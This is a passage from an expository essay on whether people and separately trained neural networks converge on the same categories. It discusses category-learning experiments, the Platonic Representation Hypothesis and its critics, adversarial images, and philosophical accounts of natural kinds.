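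Durstewitz and Buehler checked whether definitions could predict anything else. They asked, for example, whether a tall oak in a forest or a small potted orchid better matched each person's idea of a plant. Choosing the description closer to the person's own definition matched their answer 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using another person's definition matched it 60.6% of the time, so most of what the definitions could predict was common to everyone.

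They also found that some people's definitions were far from nearly everybody else's, and that such differences between people accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in distances between definitions. This suggests one common understanding that some people depart from, more than several groups with different understandings, though unusual wording could produce the same pattern.

### Crabs, bunnies and groups of fifty

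In all these studies, people answered alone. People who talk to each other have a reason to use words the same way. One might expect communication to make people within a group more alike and separate groups less alike, since each group could settle on different habits, and a larger group has more ideas to choose from.

Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021), in *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, tested this with an online game. They made a series of 1,500 shapes, each slightly different from the last, with no gaps to suggest where to divide them. They randomly assigned 1,480 people to 80 pairs and 60 larger groups, with 15 groups each of 6, 8, 24 and 50 people.

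In every round, the game paired each player with someone from the same group. Both players saw the same three shapes, but only the speaker saw which one was the target. The speaker typed a label of up to six characters, and the partner tried to pick the target. They each earned ten cents if the partner was right and lost one cent if not. Nobody saw the same shape twice, so a player who reused a label had to apply it to a new shape. Players didn't know how large their group was and learned about the rest of it only through their partners. Each played at least 100 rounds.

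The players invented nearly 5,000 labels, but each group ended up with about three to five successful ones. Guilbeault and colleagues compared groups by dividing the number of labels two groups had in common by the number that either used. If two groups each settle on three labels and have two in common, they use four different labels in total and score 50%. Separate pairs of players shared only 6% of their labels on average, compared with 35% for separate groups of 24 and 50% for separate groups of 50.

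The large groups also divided the series of shapes in similar places, while the pairs did not. This second finding is less secure because it rests on a test that detected no difference among the 15 groups of 50, and a test can miss a real difference. Playing more rounds made each pair's system more fixed but did not make the pairs' systems more alike.

### How a common label reaches critical mass

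A few labels, such as "crab" and "bunny", occurred to many players independently, while most occurred to only a handful. Guilbeault and colleagues argue that a label spreads through a group once enough members use it, and that larger groups reach this point more reliably with common labels. They set this critical mass at a quarter of the group, counting members who think of the label independently.

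If a share *p* of the population would think of a label unprompted, the chance that it reaches critical mass in a group of *N* people is

P = Σ_{*k* ≥ *N*/4} (*N* choose *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*N*−*k*).

Suppose 40% of people would think of "crab" and 2% would think of some rare label. In a pair, one person is half the group, which is enough to reach the threshold, so "crab" has a 64% chance of reaching it and the rare label has a 4% chance. In a group of 50, at least 13 people must think of a label, so "crab" has a 99% chance and the rare label has almost none.

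A four per cent chance matters in a pair because there are many rare labels. If there were 50 of them, each with the same 2% share, about two would reach the threshold in an average pair, and they would seldom be the same two in the next pair. People in a group of 50 introduce far more rare labels than people in a pair do, but any one of those labels almost never gets enough support to reach the threshold.

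Fit alone does not seem to explain why "crab" was so common, because when one partner in a pair suggested it, the pair often settled on something else. To separate popularity from fit, the researchers ran six more groups of 24 in which 37% of the players were confederates instructed to use rare labels, such as "sumo" for the shapes that people usually called "crab". Real players suggested "crab" in all six groups, but "sumo" became more popular every time. The groups also adopted the confederates' labels in every other part of the series, and shared 58% of their labels with one another, compared with 35% for ordinary groups of that size.

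So a group can adopt a label because enough people use it, even if most players would not have chosen it. The share of confederates was well above the 25% threshold and they never changed their minds, so these trials don't show how small a minority could have had the same effect.

### Where the first labels came from

The game shows that separate groups can converge on categories even when the things they sort have no boundaries. This adds to the natural-kinds explanation, which needs clusters or gaps for learners to find. But the groups were not fully independent, because every player lived in the United States and spoke English as a first language. They had grown up with the same words and many of the same picture books, so it is unsurprising that many of them thought a lumpy shape looked like a bunny.

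The players also brought existing categories to the game, since they could sort shapes by which animal or object each one resembled. Large groups then turned the most common of these resemblances into conventions. If the same game were played in a country where few people think of crabs, large groups there might agree closely with one another but not at all with the Americans. The "sumo" trials suggest this, since changing what a third of the players said at the start changed the categories the whole group settled on.

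Communication between two people may do little to bring their categories into line with anyone else's. *Communication Leads to the Emergence of Sub-optimal Category Structures* (Silvey, Kirby and Smith, 2013) reports a University of Edinburgh experiment with 25 shapes that blended into one another. Twenty people sorted the shapes alone, and ten pairs developed labels for them by playing a guessing game. The people who sorted alone made six categories on average, and the number was fairly consistent from person to person. The pairs made about ten, and the number varied much more.

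The pairs got better at the game, but the two members of a pair did not agree significantly more about how to group the shapes than two people who had sorted alone. Silvey and colleagues think the players relied on a few memorable shapes and whatever labels had worked early. The players had more to remember and spent longer on the task than the people who sorted alone, so communication may not be the only cause. Still, the result fits the 6% overlap between pairs in the larger experiment.

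Learning the same words can make people's categories more alike, even if they never speak to each other. Suffill, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024), in *Mind Melds*, showed students curved shapes of two visibly different kinds. Some heard a nonsense name, "talp" or "gek", with each shape, and others heard a burst of noise. Both groups had the same practice with the shapes, but when they later arranged shapes on a screen by similarity, the students who had heard names separated the two kinds more sharply, and their arrangements were more like one another's. Some of the agreement between English speakers who have never met may therefore come from the words they both learned growing up.

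### Passing categories down a chain

People in the Grouping Game negotiated with others of their own generation, but most of us learn our words from people who already use them. Researchers imitate this learning with a transmission chain. The first learner sees some labelled examples and then labels new things. Some of those labels become the second learner's examples, and so on.

In *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013) ran 30 chains of 13 learners each. They used the 330 colours of the World Color Survey and between two and six invented words. In 20 of the chains, the first learner's examples came from a random division of the colours, in which one word might cover a dark green, a pink and a pale yellow. Each learner saw six examples per word before labelling all 330 colours.

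The random divisions soon became regular. From the fourth learner on, the systems differed from those in the survey no more than the surveyed languages differ from one another. When the researchers shifted the final systems around the hue circle, the match got worse, so the resemblance was not just a result of learners giving neighbouring colours the same name.

A simple example helps explain why chains with different starting points can end up in the same place. Suppose there are only two ways to divide the colours, A and B, and every learner starts out 80% sure that A is right. The examples each learner sees point to the previous learner's system three times out of four. She combines them with her initial preference, then adopts each system with the probability she now gives it. If the chain starts with B, the first learner has a 66% chance of adopting A, the second 78% and the third 80%.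 The probability then stays at about 80%, where it would also settle if the chain had started with A.

Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that this holds for any number of systems. If learners choose in this way, the chance of finding each system far down the chain equals the learners' initial preference for it, whichever system the chain started with. Any similarity between chains at the end therefore comes from the inductive bias of the people in them, which for colours includes the way their eyes work.

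A chain can also exaggerate a bias. If the learners in the example always adopted the likelier system, they would choose A even when the examples pointed to B, because B would still be only 43% likely. Every chain would switch to A at once and stay there. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes experiments with a similar outcome. Individual learners had only a weak tendency to make an invented language more regular, but the chains ended with no unpredictable variation. So two societies could have identical categories after many generations even if their members were only slightly inclined towards them.

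The learners in the colour chains all spoke English, which raises the same doubt as the Grouping Game. Xu and colleagues asked nine other English speakers to sort the colours using six English words. The nine agreed with one another much more than the chains agreed with them, so the learners had not simply restored the English system. But English could still have influenced them, and Xu and colleagues say that only chains of people with many different first languages would settle whether it did.

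Chains of learners don't always end with the same category boundaries. In *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open-Ended, Continuous World*, Carr, Smith and colleagues (2016) ran four chains of ten people, who could use as many words as they liked to name triangles drawn at random from about six million billion possibilities. The first learner in each chain saw 48 triangles with 48 random names. By the tenth learner, three of the chains had only six or seven words left, and the fourth used "mika" for every triangle.

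In the three chains that kept several words, learners mostly sorted triangles by shape and size, and ignored their position and orientation on the screen. Other people used the same two features when they rated how alike the triangles were. But the boundaries between categories differed from chain to chain, so the learners seem to have shared a similarity space but not a way to divide it. Colours may have produced closer agreement because some hues look more distinct than others, because the experimenters fixed the number of words, or because the learners already knew how English divides colours.

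When Carr and colleagues had two learners in each generation use the words to pick out triangles for each other, the chains generally kept more words. A word that covers many triangles, such as "mika", is very easy to learn but useless for telling a partner which of six triangles you mean. Even so, the most successful pair found the right triangle only 46 times out of 96, compared with the 16 expected from guessing. Carr and colleagues suspect that partners often disagreed about which triangles a word covered, although both had learned it from the same examples.

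## Do artificial networks trained separately form the same categories?

The people who learned names for triangles seemed to share a similarity space, although they divided it in different places. Researchers can only infer people's similarity spaces from what they say and do, but they can measure an artificial network's directly. A network is a program made of many simple units, and training adjusts the connections between them until the network does some task well. When the network receives a photograph, each unit takes a numerical value. If we treat these values as coordinates, the photograph becomes a point in a similarity space with one dimension per unit.

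### Spaces with different dimensions

In 1989, the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that brains represent meaning by placing related concepts at nearby points in a space of possible brain states. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this doesn't explain how two people's concepts can be alike. We can compare two positions if they are in the same space, but two spaces are the same only if their dimensions have the same meaning. Two brains have different numbers of cells with different connections. To match up their dimensions, we would already need to know what makes two things in different heads mean the same, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

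Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the dimensions of the two spaces don't need to match. They measured the distances between items within each space, then calculated the correlation between the two lists of distances.

Suppose Ada's network has one unit, with a value of 1 for a teacup, 2 for a mug and 5 for a flowerpot. Ben's has three units, with values of (0, 0, 0), (1, 2, 2) and (4, 8, 8) for the same objects. Cleo's has one unit, with values of 1, 4 and 5.

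| | Teacup to mug | Mug to flowerpot | Teacup to flowerpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Cleo | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The distances in Ben's network are all three times those in Ada's, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1, even though his network's space has three dimensions and hers has one. Cleo's network puts the mug next to the flowerpot, and the correlation between its distances and those in Ada's network is only 0.14.

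Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they compared to the senses of different species. The first code was a list of 12 light intensities. The second was the same intensities in binary, and the third spread each intensity over five units. The fourth numbered the samples from 1 to 627. Because the samples were in order of colour, these numbers carried some information about the categories but none about the light.

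Networks with the same code but different random starting connections had correlations above 0.87. Networks with different codes had correlations above 0.8 when the codes were among the first three. But those codes were already similar, since the distances between samples in the first and third had a correlation of nearly 1 before any training. The serial numbers were a harder test, and networks that used them matched the others less well. In a second experiment, with less training, that correlation was only about 0.3.

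These results answer the objection that nobody can compare two such spaces. They are weaker evidence that separate learners reach the same categories, because the experimenters taught every network the same five colours, much as other experimenters rewarded pigeons for recognising trees.

Matching distances also don't show what the points represent. Suppose a network responds the same way to dogs and to wolves in dim light. We could say it represents dogs and sometimes makes mistakes, or that it represents "dogs or dimly lit wolves" and makes none. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on correlation can't solve it. Two networks could also have matching distances while responding to different features, if those features happen to go together in the test pictures. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that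 mistaken inferences about how networks work could explain contradictory findings on whether networks represent images as primates do.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) started the current debate in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by proposing that as networks become larger and more capable, their similarity spaces are converging on a shared statistical model of the world, even if the networks learn from different data and for different purposes. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. A photograph of a teacup and a sentence about it are like two shadows of one object, and Huh and colleagues think networks that learn from either will come to represent the world behind them.

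Their measure compares neighbours instead of distances. For each item, they list the *k* nearest other items in each network's space and count how many are on both lists. The score is the average share:

(1/*n*) Σ_*i* |*N*_A(*i*) ∩ *N*_B(*i*)| / *k*,

where *n* is the number of items and *N*_A(*i*) is the set of items nearest to item *i* in network A. If *k* is 10 and the two lists for the teacup have four items in common, the teacup contributes 0.4.

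Huh and colleagues gave vision networks 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. They then checked whether, for example, the pictures that a vision network placed nearest to a picture of a bridge went with the captions that a language model placed nearest to the bridge's caption. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to match the vision networks more closely. The researchers also compared 78 vision networks with one another and found that those that did well on many tasks were more alike than those that did badly.

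The highest agreement between pictures and captions was only about 0.16, so the two lists of ten shared about 1.6 items on average. Unrelated networks would share about 0.1 items. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 meant weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

Huh and colleagues proposed three causes for the trend. First, a network trained on many tasks has fewer good solutions available than a network trained on one. Second, if there is a best solution, larger networks are more likely to get close to it. Third, networks tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency may be stronger in larger ones. The third cause is a shared inductive bias, so it may not apply to learners with a different bias. The first depends on the tasks, and Huh and colleagues accept that a system for predicting protein structure may have little in common with one for driving a car.

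They also offer a proof for an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events produce the same ones. Certain learners, which learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time, end up measuring the similarity of *a* and *b* by

log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))],

apart from a constant. This compares how often the two occur together with how often they would by chance. If teacups and kettles each appear 10% of the time and they appear together 5% of the time, their similarity is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. If they appear together only 1% of the time, as chance predicts, it is 0. Since each picture corresponds to one sentence, these frequencies are the same for pictures and for sentences. A learner that sees only pictures and one that sees only sentences will therefore have the same similarity space.

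Real captions leave a lot out, so many different pictures could fit the same caption. Huh and colleagues point out that words may not fully convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". They found that agreement increased with more detailed captions, as their argument implies.

### Correcting for the size of the networks

Larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons. One affects measures that compare the whole arrangement of items, such as the popular centered kernel alignment (CKA). If two networks each have *d* units whose values are pure noise, their CKA score for *n* items will be roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 items, that is 0.2 for networks with 256 units and 0.8 for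 networks with 4,096, although the networks have nothing in common.

The other reason is that researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 chances to match, while two 40-layer networks have 1,600.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both much as researchers correct the Rand index for chance. They shuffle the captions so they no longer match the pictures, then repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they find the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. The corrected score is (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), where *s* is the original score, or 0 if *s* is below τ.

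Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairings of a vision network with a language model. It lowered the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which items are close to which, but not on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

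A reply by You, Jang and colleagues (2026), *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argues that this comparison changed two things at once. Unlike the nearest-neighbour score, CKA covers the whole space and depends on exact numerical similarities. To separate the two, the researchers joined all 1,024 items in each space with the shortest possible network of links and counted the links the two spaces shared. This score also survived the correction, and its rank correlation with the nearest-neighbour score was 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

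They then gave less weight to a shared link or neighbour if the two networks disagreed about its length. In a moderately strict version, a 10% difference in length reduced the weight to about 0.39. The scores fell to 39% of their original values for neighbours and 35% for links. Any stricter rule would lower the scores, but this one also weakened the tendency of larger networks to agree more. So networks agree much more about which things are related than about how far apart they are.

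However, the new measure is less global than it sounds. The shortest set of links always joins each item to its nearest neighbour, and those links make up at least half of the set, so the two scores probably rise and fall together.

### Coarse agreement and fine agreement

In a set of only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a photograph of a car may just be the only other vehicles. In a larger set, a vision network might find cars photographed from the same angle, while a language model finds captions about the same model of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by searching for neighbours among up to 15 million pictures and captions. Agreement between vision and language networks on the ten nearest fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of networks that both used pictures, or both used text, did not show this drop.

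Agreement stayed stable when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of items (10,000 in a set of a million) instead of the nearest ten. Vision networks and language models therefore seem to agree on broad groups but arrange the members of each group differently. Koepke and colleagues take this as evidence against a single shared representation. For everyday categories, though, broad agreement may be enough, since two learners can both recognise cars without agreeing on which two cars are most alike.

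Koepke and colleagues also found that among newer language models, better ones no longer agreed more with vision networks. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suspected that the captions caused this. They compared 21 language models' scores on a broad exam with the models' agreement with a vision network. The correlation was 0.46 with the short, untidy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions that people had written for the purpose. It was still 0.59 after another model shortened the detailed captions to about a tenth of their length, so the cleanness of captions seems to matter more than their length.

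Their comparison also helps to put Huh and colleagues' 0.16 in context:

| What the two networks receive | Items searched | Share of the ten nearest neighbours in common |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated information (chance) | 1,024 | 0.01 |
| Pictures and Wikipedia captions (Koepke and colleagues) | 1,024 | 0.135 |
| Pictures and web captions (Koepke and colleagues) | 15 million | 0.008 |
| Pictures and carefully written captions (Herbst and colleagues) | 1,024 | above 0.3 |
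| The same pictures (Herbst and colleagues) | 1,024 | up to 0.54 |

Even two vision networks given the same pictures share only about half of their nearest neighbours, so an overlap of 0.3 is a large part of what we could expect. Herbst and colleagues used sets of 1,024 items throughout, so better captions explain the missing trend but not the drop in larger sets. Koepke and colleagues report that richer captions did not produce agreement on fine detail.

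None of these scores compares category boundaries, which can differ even between networks whose similarity spaces match.

### Do people and networks use the same dimensions?

Networks could agree with one another without agreeing with people. In 2020, Martin Hebart and colleagues reported a study in which people saw three objects at a time, drawn from a set of 1,854, and picked the odd one out. The researchers could predict most of the answers from 49 dimensions, such as how metallic an object is or whether it has to do with food. In 2025, Changde Du and colleagues gave the same task to a language model and to a model that also accepts images. They found 66 dimensions for each model, most of them easy to interpret and many similar to the human ones.

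Networks that learn only to label photographs seem to differ more from people. In 2025, Florian Mahner and colleagues compared one such network with people and found that it relied more on visual properties, such as shape and texture, while people relied more on what the objects were.

*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) provides further evidence from cases where people had judged which of several images best fit a caption. The vision networks' representations of the preferred images matched the language models' representation of the caption more closely than their representations of the other images did.

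Huh and colleagues repeated an earlier finding that the distances between colour words in language models resemble the distances people perceive between colours. They got roughly the same arrangement from how often colours occur together in photographs. The language models had no direct access to vision, but they learned from text written by people who can see, so the similarity is not independent of human vision.

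### Small changes to pictures

A network and a person can agree about ordinary photographs but disagree greatly about unusual ones. A researcher can make a network classify a photograph of an apple as a toaster by changing the image so slightly that a person hardly notices. Researchers call such altered photographs adversarial images.

The trick works because many tiny changes can add up. Suppose a simple network receives 150,000 brightness values, about as many as a small colour photograph has. It multiplies each by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results, and labels the image "toaster" if the total is high enough. If you move every value up or down by one step at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically shifts by about 0.4. If you instead raise every value that has a positive weight by one step and lower every value that has a negative weight by one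 step, the total goes up by 150. A person would hardly see the difference in either case. Real networks are more complicated but have the same weakness.

The network and the person may have agreed about every apple anyone had photographed, yet their concepts apply to different sets of things. The same was true of the speakers who agreed about every emerald until 2036, but here a researcher can find the disagreement immediately by looking for it.

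Networks trained separately often make the same mistakes. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that images designed to fool one network could also fool another trained on different pictures. This suggests that separate networks converge on some of the same patterns, including some that people don't use.

The difference may depend partly on how networks are built. The forum post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes work by Stanislav Fort and a colleague, who gave networks several copies of each picture at different resolutions and required them to classify the picture consistently. These networks were harder to fool, and the changes that still fooled them made sense to people. A cloud altered to be classified as a mountain had a dark outline, with the white of the cloud as snow, and an elephant altered to be classified as a dinosaur had green skin and spikes. The post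 concludes that networks can learn humanlike categories from internet pictures, but only if their design makes them treat an object the same way at different scales.

That conclusion now looks too strong. Jie Zhang and three colleagues later attacked the same kind of network with better methods and cut its accuracy from 62% to 4% on one standard set of pictures. The earlier attacks may have found only the changes that made sense to people and missed others. Training at several resolutions may still bring networks closer to people, but it doesn't remove the hidden disagreement between them.

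### How separate are these networks?

Many networks learn from overlapping data. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that the language models GPT, Llama and PaLM all learned from Wikipedia, collections of books and parts of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. If two of them put "weed" near "thistle", both may have learned this from the same gardening pages. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) concedes that models of this size cannot be trained on completely independent data.

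Comparing a vision network with a language model avoids most of the direct overlap, because one learns from pictures and the other from text. But people produced both, and they tend to photograph things they have words for, usually one at a time and near the middle of the frame. The test also relies on captions, whose writers chose what to mention about each picture. Some of the agreement between the two networks therefore comes from categories that the photographers and writers already shared.

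Networks also have similar designs, but that alone doesn't make them form the same categories. *Displacement Geometry* reports almost no similarity between untrained networks, which have the usual designs but random connections. Similar designs could still lead networks to learn the same things from their data, and a test on untrained networks can't rule this out.

A better way to separate these influences is to change one and keep the others the same. Laakso and Cottrell did this for size by varying the number of units in the middle layer of their colour networks from three to ten. The average correlation between networks with the same code was still 0.93.

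*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) compares models trained on the same text with different tasks. Most language models learn to predict the next word. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) instead learns to predict its own representation of one part or version of an input from another. After 21.6 million training samples, the JEPA's representations matched those of vision networks as closely as a next-word model's did after 900 million. So how closely two networks' representations match depends heavily on their training tasks, as well as on their size and data.

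The same work reports that a JEPA with 109 million adjustable connections scored 0.184 for agreement with vision networks, against 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion. This comparison is less clear, because the JEPA had learned from text that accompanied 940 million web images, and learning from text about pictures may partly explain its higher score.

In a 2015 study that Huh and colleagues discuss, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi compared a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects, with one trained on photographs of places. They joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of the other, with a simple adjustable layer in between, and the combined network still worked well. The early layers, which mostly respond to edges and simple patterns, were easier to exchange than the later ones. Although the two sets of photographs were different,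 people had taken and labelled both.

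## Does agreement between minds show that a category belongs to the world?

Separately trained networks may agree partly because people took all the photographs the networks learned from. People may also group things alike for reasons that have little to do with the things themselves.

Different peoples can agree on a group of stars whether or not the stars are physically related. Peoples on several continents have treated the Pleiades, a small cluster of bright stars, as a group. These stars formed from one cloud of gas about 100 million years ago and still move through space together. Many peoples of the southern hemisphere have also grouped the four brightest stars of the Southern Cross. But the star at the top of the cross is about 90 light years from Earth, while the other three are about 300 light years away. People group these four because they are bright and look close together from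 Earth.

### From agreement to the world

It would be surprising for many separate minds to arrive at a category that was not there in the world, but how surprising depends on what else the minds have in common. Minds with the same senses and learning biases may all see a group where there is none. Minds with the same needs will find the same categories useful. Every farming people, for example, has a use for a word like "weed". Minds that share a culture may have learned the category from one another.

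Suppose you think there is an even chance that some group of stars belongs together. If it does, people will agree that it does 90% of the time. If it doesn't, they will still agree 80% of the time, because people tend to group bright points that look close together. Their agreement raises the probability only from 50% to 53%. Asking another thousand people barely helps, because they have the same kind of eyes and see the stars from the same planet. Now suppose a visitor from a distant planet would pick out these stars 60% of the time if they belong together and 5% of the time if they don't. If the visitor picks them out, that alone raises the probability from 50% to 92%.

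Shared senses and the world can both help explain why minds agree on a category. If our ancestors survived partly because their eyes picked out real clusters, as Quine supposed, then the world helps explain why we all have such eyes. But natural selection also keeps senses that are merely good enough, like those of the frog, which snaps at pellets as well as flies.

### Categories that suit many inquirers

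Most philosophers treat wide agreement as at best a sign that a category is a natural kind. In *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks*, Franklin-Hall (2014) instead defines natural kinds as the categories that would serve a wide range of inquirers. She reaches this definition by correcting two simpler ones.

If natural kinds were whatever categories best served our aims, they would depend too much on what our aims happened to be. If we only wanted to pick out three particular ceiling fans and one geranium, those four things would be a natural kind, which almost nobody would accept. We might count only the aims of describing, predicting and explaining things. That would help, but natural kinds would still depend too much on which questions scientists happened to ask. For example, tooth wear depends partly on an animal's surroundings, so an animal's teeth can be worn more like those of another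 species nearby than like those of its own species elsewhere. If scientists had studied only features like tooth wear, species would not have been natural kinds on this view.

Franklin-Hall therefore adds other possible inquirers, whom she calls neighbouring agents. Their interests and mental abilities differ somewhat from ours. On her account, a natural kind is a grouping that serves both us and most of these neighbours well, though it needn't be the best possible grouping for each of them. She calls such categories bottlenecks because inquirers with different purposes arrive at them, as liquid from all parts of a bottle flows to its neck.

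Some universes might have no categories like this. She argues that ours has them partly because features come in clusters. Inquirers who study different features of tigers will often need the category of tigers, much as Ada and Ben used different features but sorted objects the same way.

Another reason is that one category can be useful for many purposes. Nerve cells in snails and seals differ in many ways, but they all release chemical signals in response to chemical signals, which helps explain many things animals do. One scientist might study how seals balance and another how snails feed, and both would need the category of nerve cells.

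The definition also excludes categories that suit us only because we are used to them. Sailors can navigate by the constellations they grew up with, but they could have navigated just as well by others. Some neighbouring inquirers who grew up with different constellations would find those easier to use. The Southern Cross is therefore not a natural kind, no matter how many people recognise it.

### Why natural kinds would still depend on us

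Franklin-Hall calls her account anti-realist. She defines realism about natural kinds as the view that at least some facts about which kinds are natural don't depend on minds at all. On her account, these facts depend on us in two ways. The definition refers to us, since the neighbours are inquirers similar to us. And it is the right definition because it fits our values and judgements, not because of any fact independent of us. She doesn't deny that tigers would have stripes if nobody had ever seen one. She assumes for the sake of argument that features are independent of minds, and leaves open whether causes are.

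She gives up realism mainly because it makes our knowledge of natural kinds hard to explain. We learn about natural kinds mostly from scientists, whose categories depend on what they want to explain. She cites the philosopher Robin Hendry, who suggests that if early chemists had cared more about the speed of reactions, chemists might have defined the elements partly by atomic weight rather than by atomic number alone. If natural kinds were wholly independent of us, we would have been very lucky to develop the interests that led us to them.

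The need to succeed would not lead all scientists to our categories. Franklin-Hall imagines one scientist who wants to explain every detail of every individual, and another who cares only about very broad patterns. The first might put each animal in its own category, and the second might use far fewer categories than we do. A realist might answer that scientists with the wrong interests would fail and have to change course, but both of these scientists could succeed by their own standards.

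Her own account leaves less luck to explain. We can work out what we mean by a natural kind by examining our judgements about particular cases and revising them until they are consistent. We then use ordinary facts about the world to find out which categories fit that meaning.

We can still make mistakes, so there is room for scientific progress. Doctors once believed that childlessness gave women a cluster of symptoms, including delusions and shortness of breath, and concluded that hysteria was a natural kind of disease, but they were wrong about the symptoms. Biologists could be right about every animal but overestimate how useful a category is. Grouping animals by body shape helps explain how they swim and fly, but grouping them by ancestry helps answer many more questions. We could also misunderstand what a natural kind is. But if we made none of these mistakes, we could not be wrong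 about which kinds are natural, whereas a realist would say we still could be.

### Who chooses the neighbours?

Franklin-Hall accepts in a footnote that we fix both how inquirers are arranged and how close they must be to count. She thinks we can judge closeness intuitively. For example, an inquirer who shares all our interests except our interest in wombat behaviour is closer to us than one who cares only about how fast animals move.

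The choice of which inquirers count as neighbours can change which categories count as natural kinds. Suppose there are 20 neighbours, and classifying animals by species serves 16 of them well. Species are then natural kinds. If we extend the range to include another 40 inquirers less like us, and species serve only 10 of those, then species serve 26 of the 60, which is no longer a majority, although nothing about the animals has changed. Franklin-Hall could reply that the best examples of natural kinds would still qualify under any reasonable choice of range. That may be true of gold, but it is less obvious for species.

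If natural kinds are by definition the categories that serve many inquirers, it also seems empty to say that a category serves many inquirers because it is a natural kind. That would be like saying that a book sells well because it is a bestseller. But something else, such as the plot, can explain the sales. In the same way, clustered features can explain why inquirers with different aims all need the category of tigers, and "natural kind" is then a name for the result.

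I think this reply works, but it means that Franklin-Hall's account explains agreement in the same way as Boyd's.

It also relies on Franklin-Hall's assumption that features like "grue" and "blick" don't count as ordinary features. If they did, there would be clusters everywhere, and each would be useful to some possible inquirer. She admits that leaving such features out is notoriously difficult to justify.

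### Are there categories in the world at all?

Realists could also reply that we don't need luck to find natural kinds if there are a great many of them. A scientist who prefers fine detail and one who prefers broad patterns may both have found real categories. In *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, the philosopher Anjan Chakravartty calls this position hyperrealism and argues that it fails.

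He distinguishes two ways our interests could affect our categories. They could act as a filter, so that we choose among categories that exist anyway, or they could help create the categories. Only the filter is compatible with realism. But people make successful predictions with many overlapping categories. Zoologists separate whales from fish, while fishers may have good reasons to group them together. Many peoples class bats with birds, and both groups have wings and light bones, spread seeds and eat insects.

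Hyperrealists have to decide which of these categories exist independently of us. If they accept only the scientific or important ones, they need a reason that doesn't depend on what people care about, and Chakravartty finds none. If they accept every category that supports successful predictions, they have to include money, which exists only because people think of it as money.

The argument about money is the weaker part. A realist could accept every useful category except those that would disappear if people stopped believing in them, and we can often tell which those are. But the realist would then have to accept so many categories that agreement would no longer single any out.

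Chakravartty keeps a different kind of realism. Some philosophers think that tables don't strictly exist, only particles arranged in the shape of a table. They can still agree that a table is 80 centimetres high, because the particles make that claim true. In the same way, similarities, clusters and causes can make claims about tigers true even if the category of tigers doesn't exist as a separate thing in the world. On this view, agreement could be evidence that a cluster exists without being evidence that the world itself contains a boundary around it.

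### Tidy categories and orcs

The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed a test of naturalness that starts from the mind. He represents concepts as regions in a similarity space and holds that a natural concept must be convex, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. Green is convex, but grue is not. Suppose a yellowish-green stone is first examined in 2034 and a greenish-blue one in 2044. If greenish-blue counts as blue, both are grue. A stone halfway between them would be plain green and first examined in 2039, so it would not be grue.

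Igor Douven and Gärdenfors later added that natural concepts should be economical, for example by being informative without taking up too much memory. They hold that such concepts are natural even though they depend on minds, because people's concepts have adapted to the world through evolution and experience.

Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, object that this "cognitive naturalness" solves only one of two problems. Gärdenfors's test gives a good account of which few of the vast number of possible categories are easy for people to use, but it doesn't show that these few correspond to anything outside the mind. The concept of an orc is probably as tidy as the concept of a dog, and readers of fantasy novels can agree about what orcs are like even though orcs don't exist.

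Colour is a less extreme case. Colour concepts respond to something in the world, but they also depend on how human vision works. Scholz and Vosgerau argue that evolution can't guarantee accurate concepts, because inaccurate ones can also help us survive.

They propose adding Vosgerau's theory of ecological empiricism, which holds that natural concepts pick out properties we discover by interacting with the world. People learn which sensations follow which actions. Some of these links depend on custom, such as the link between spaghetti and a fork. Others depend much more on the world. For example, nobody can carry a rod sideways through an opening narrower than the rod's length, whatever their customs. Scientists design measuring instruments to find the most stable links and to reduce the influence of the person taking the measurement.

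Requiring measurement would exclude orcs, since nobody can measure one. It is less helpful for setting the boundaries between categories. Two people can measure a rod and agree that it is 90 centimetres long, but the measurement doesn't determine whether the rod belongs with the long ones or the short ones.

### Sharks, dolphins and concepts

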